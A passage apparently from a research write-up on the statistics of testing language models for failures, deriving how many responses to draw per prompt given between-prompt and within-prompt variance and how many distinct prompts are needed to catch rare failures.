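The same consistency makes testing cheaper. Let B be the variance in failure probability between prompts and W the average variance between draws from the same prompt. A test with N prompts and k draws from each estimates the average failure rate with a variance of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right).$$

Extra draws reduce only the second part. If finding a new prompt costs as much as c draws, the best number of draws per prompt for a fixed budget is

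$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{B}}.$$

As entropy falls, the variance from random draws (W) shrinks relative to the variance between prompts (B), so the test should use fewer draws per prompt. In Biroli's fitted model, random draws accounted for 83% of the variance in the base model and 50% in the tuned model. If adding a prompt uses as much of the test budget as 25 draws, the best number of draws per prompt is about 11 for the base model and 5 for the tuned model. If random draws accounted for only 5% of the variance, one draw per prompt would be enough.

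The money saved on draws is best spent on new prompts, including rewordings of the same requests. If one prompt in 1,000 fails every time, a tester needs about 3,000 different prompts for a 95% chance of finding a failure, and extra draws from a few safe prompts will not reveal one.

Testers have to establish that the model is consistent before they draw fewer responses per prompt. Ten refusals in a row show only that a prompt's failure probability is below 26%, at 95% confidence. A tester could draw many responses to a random sample of prompts, estimate W and B from those, and then choose how many to draw for the remaining prompts. Those estimates may not hold for jailbreaks or other kinds of prompt, so each kind needs its own sample.
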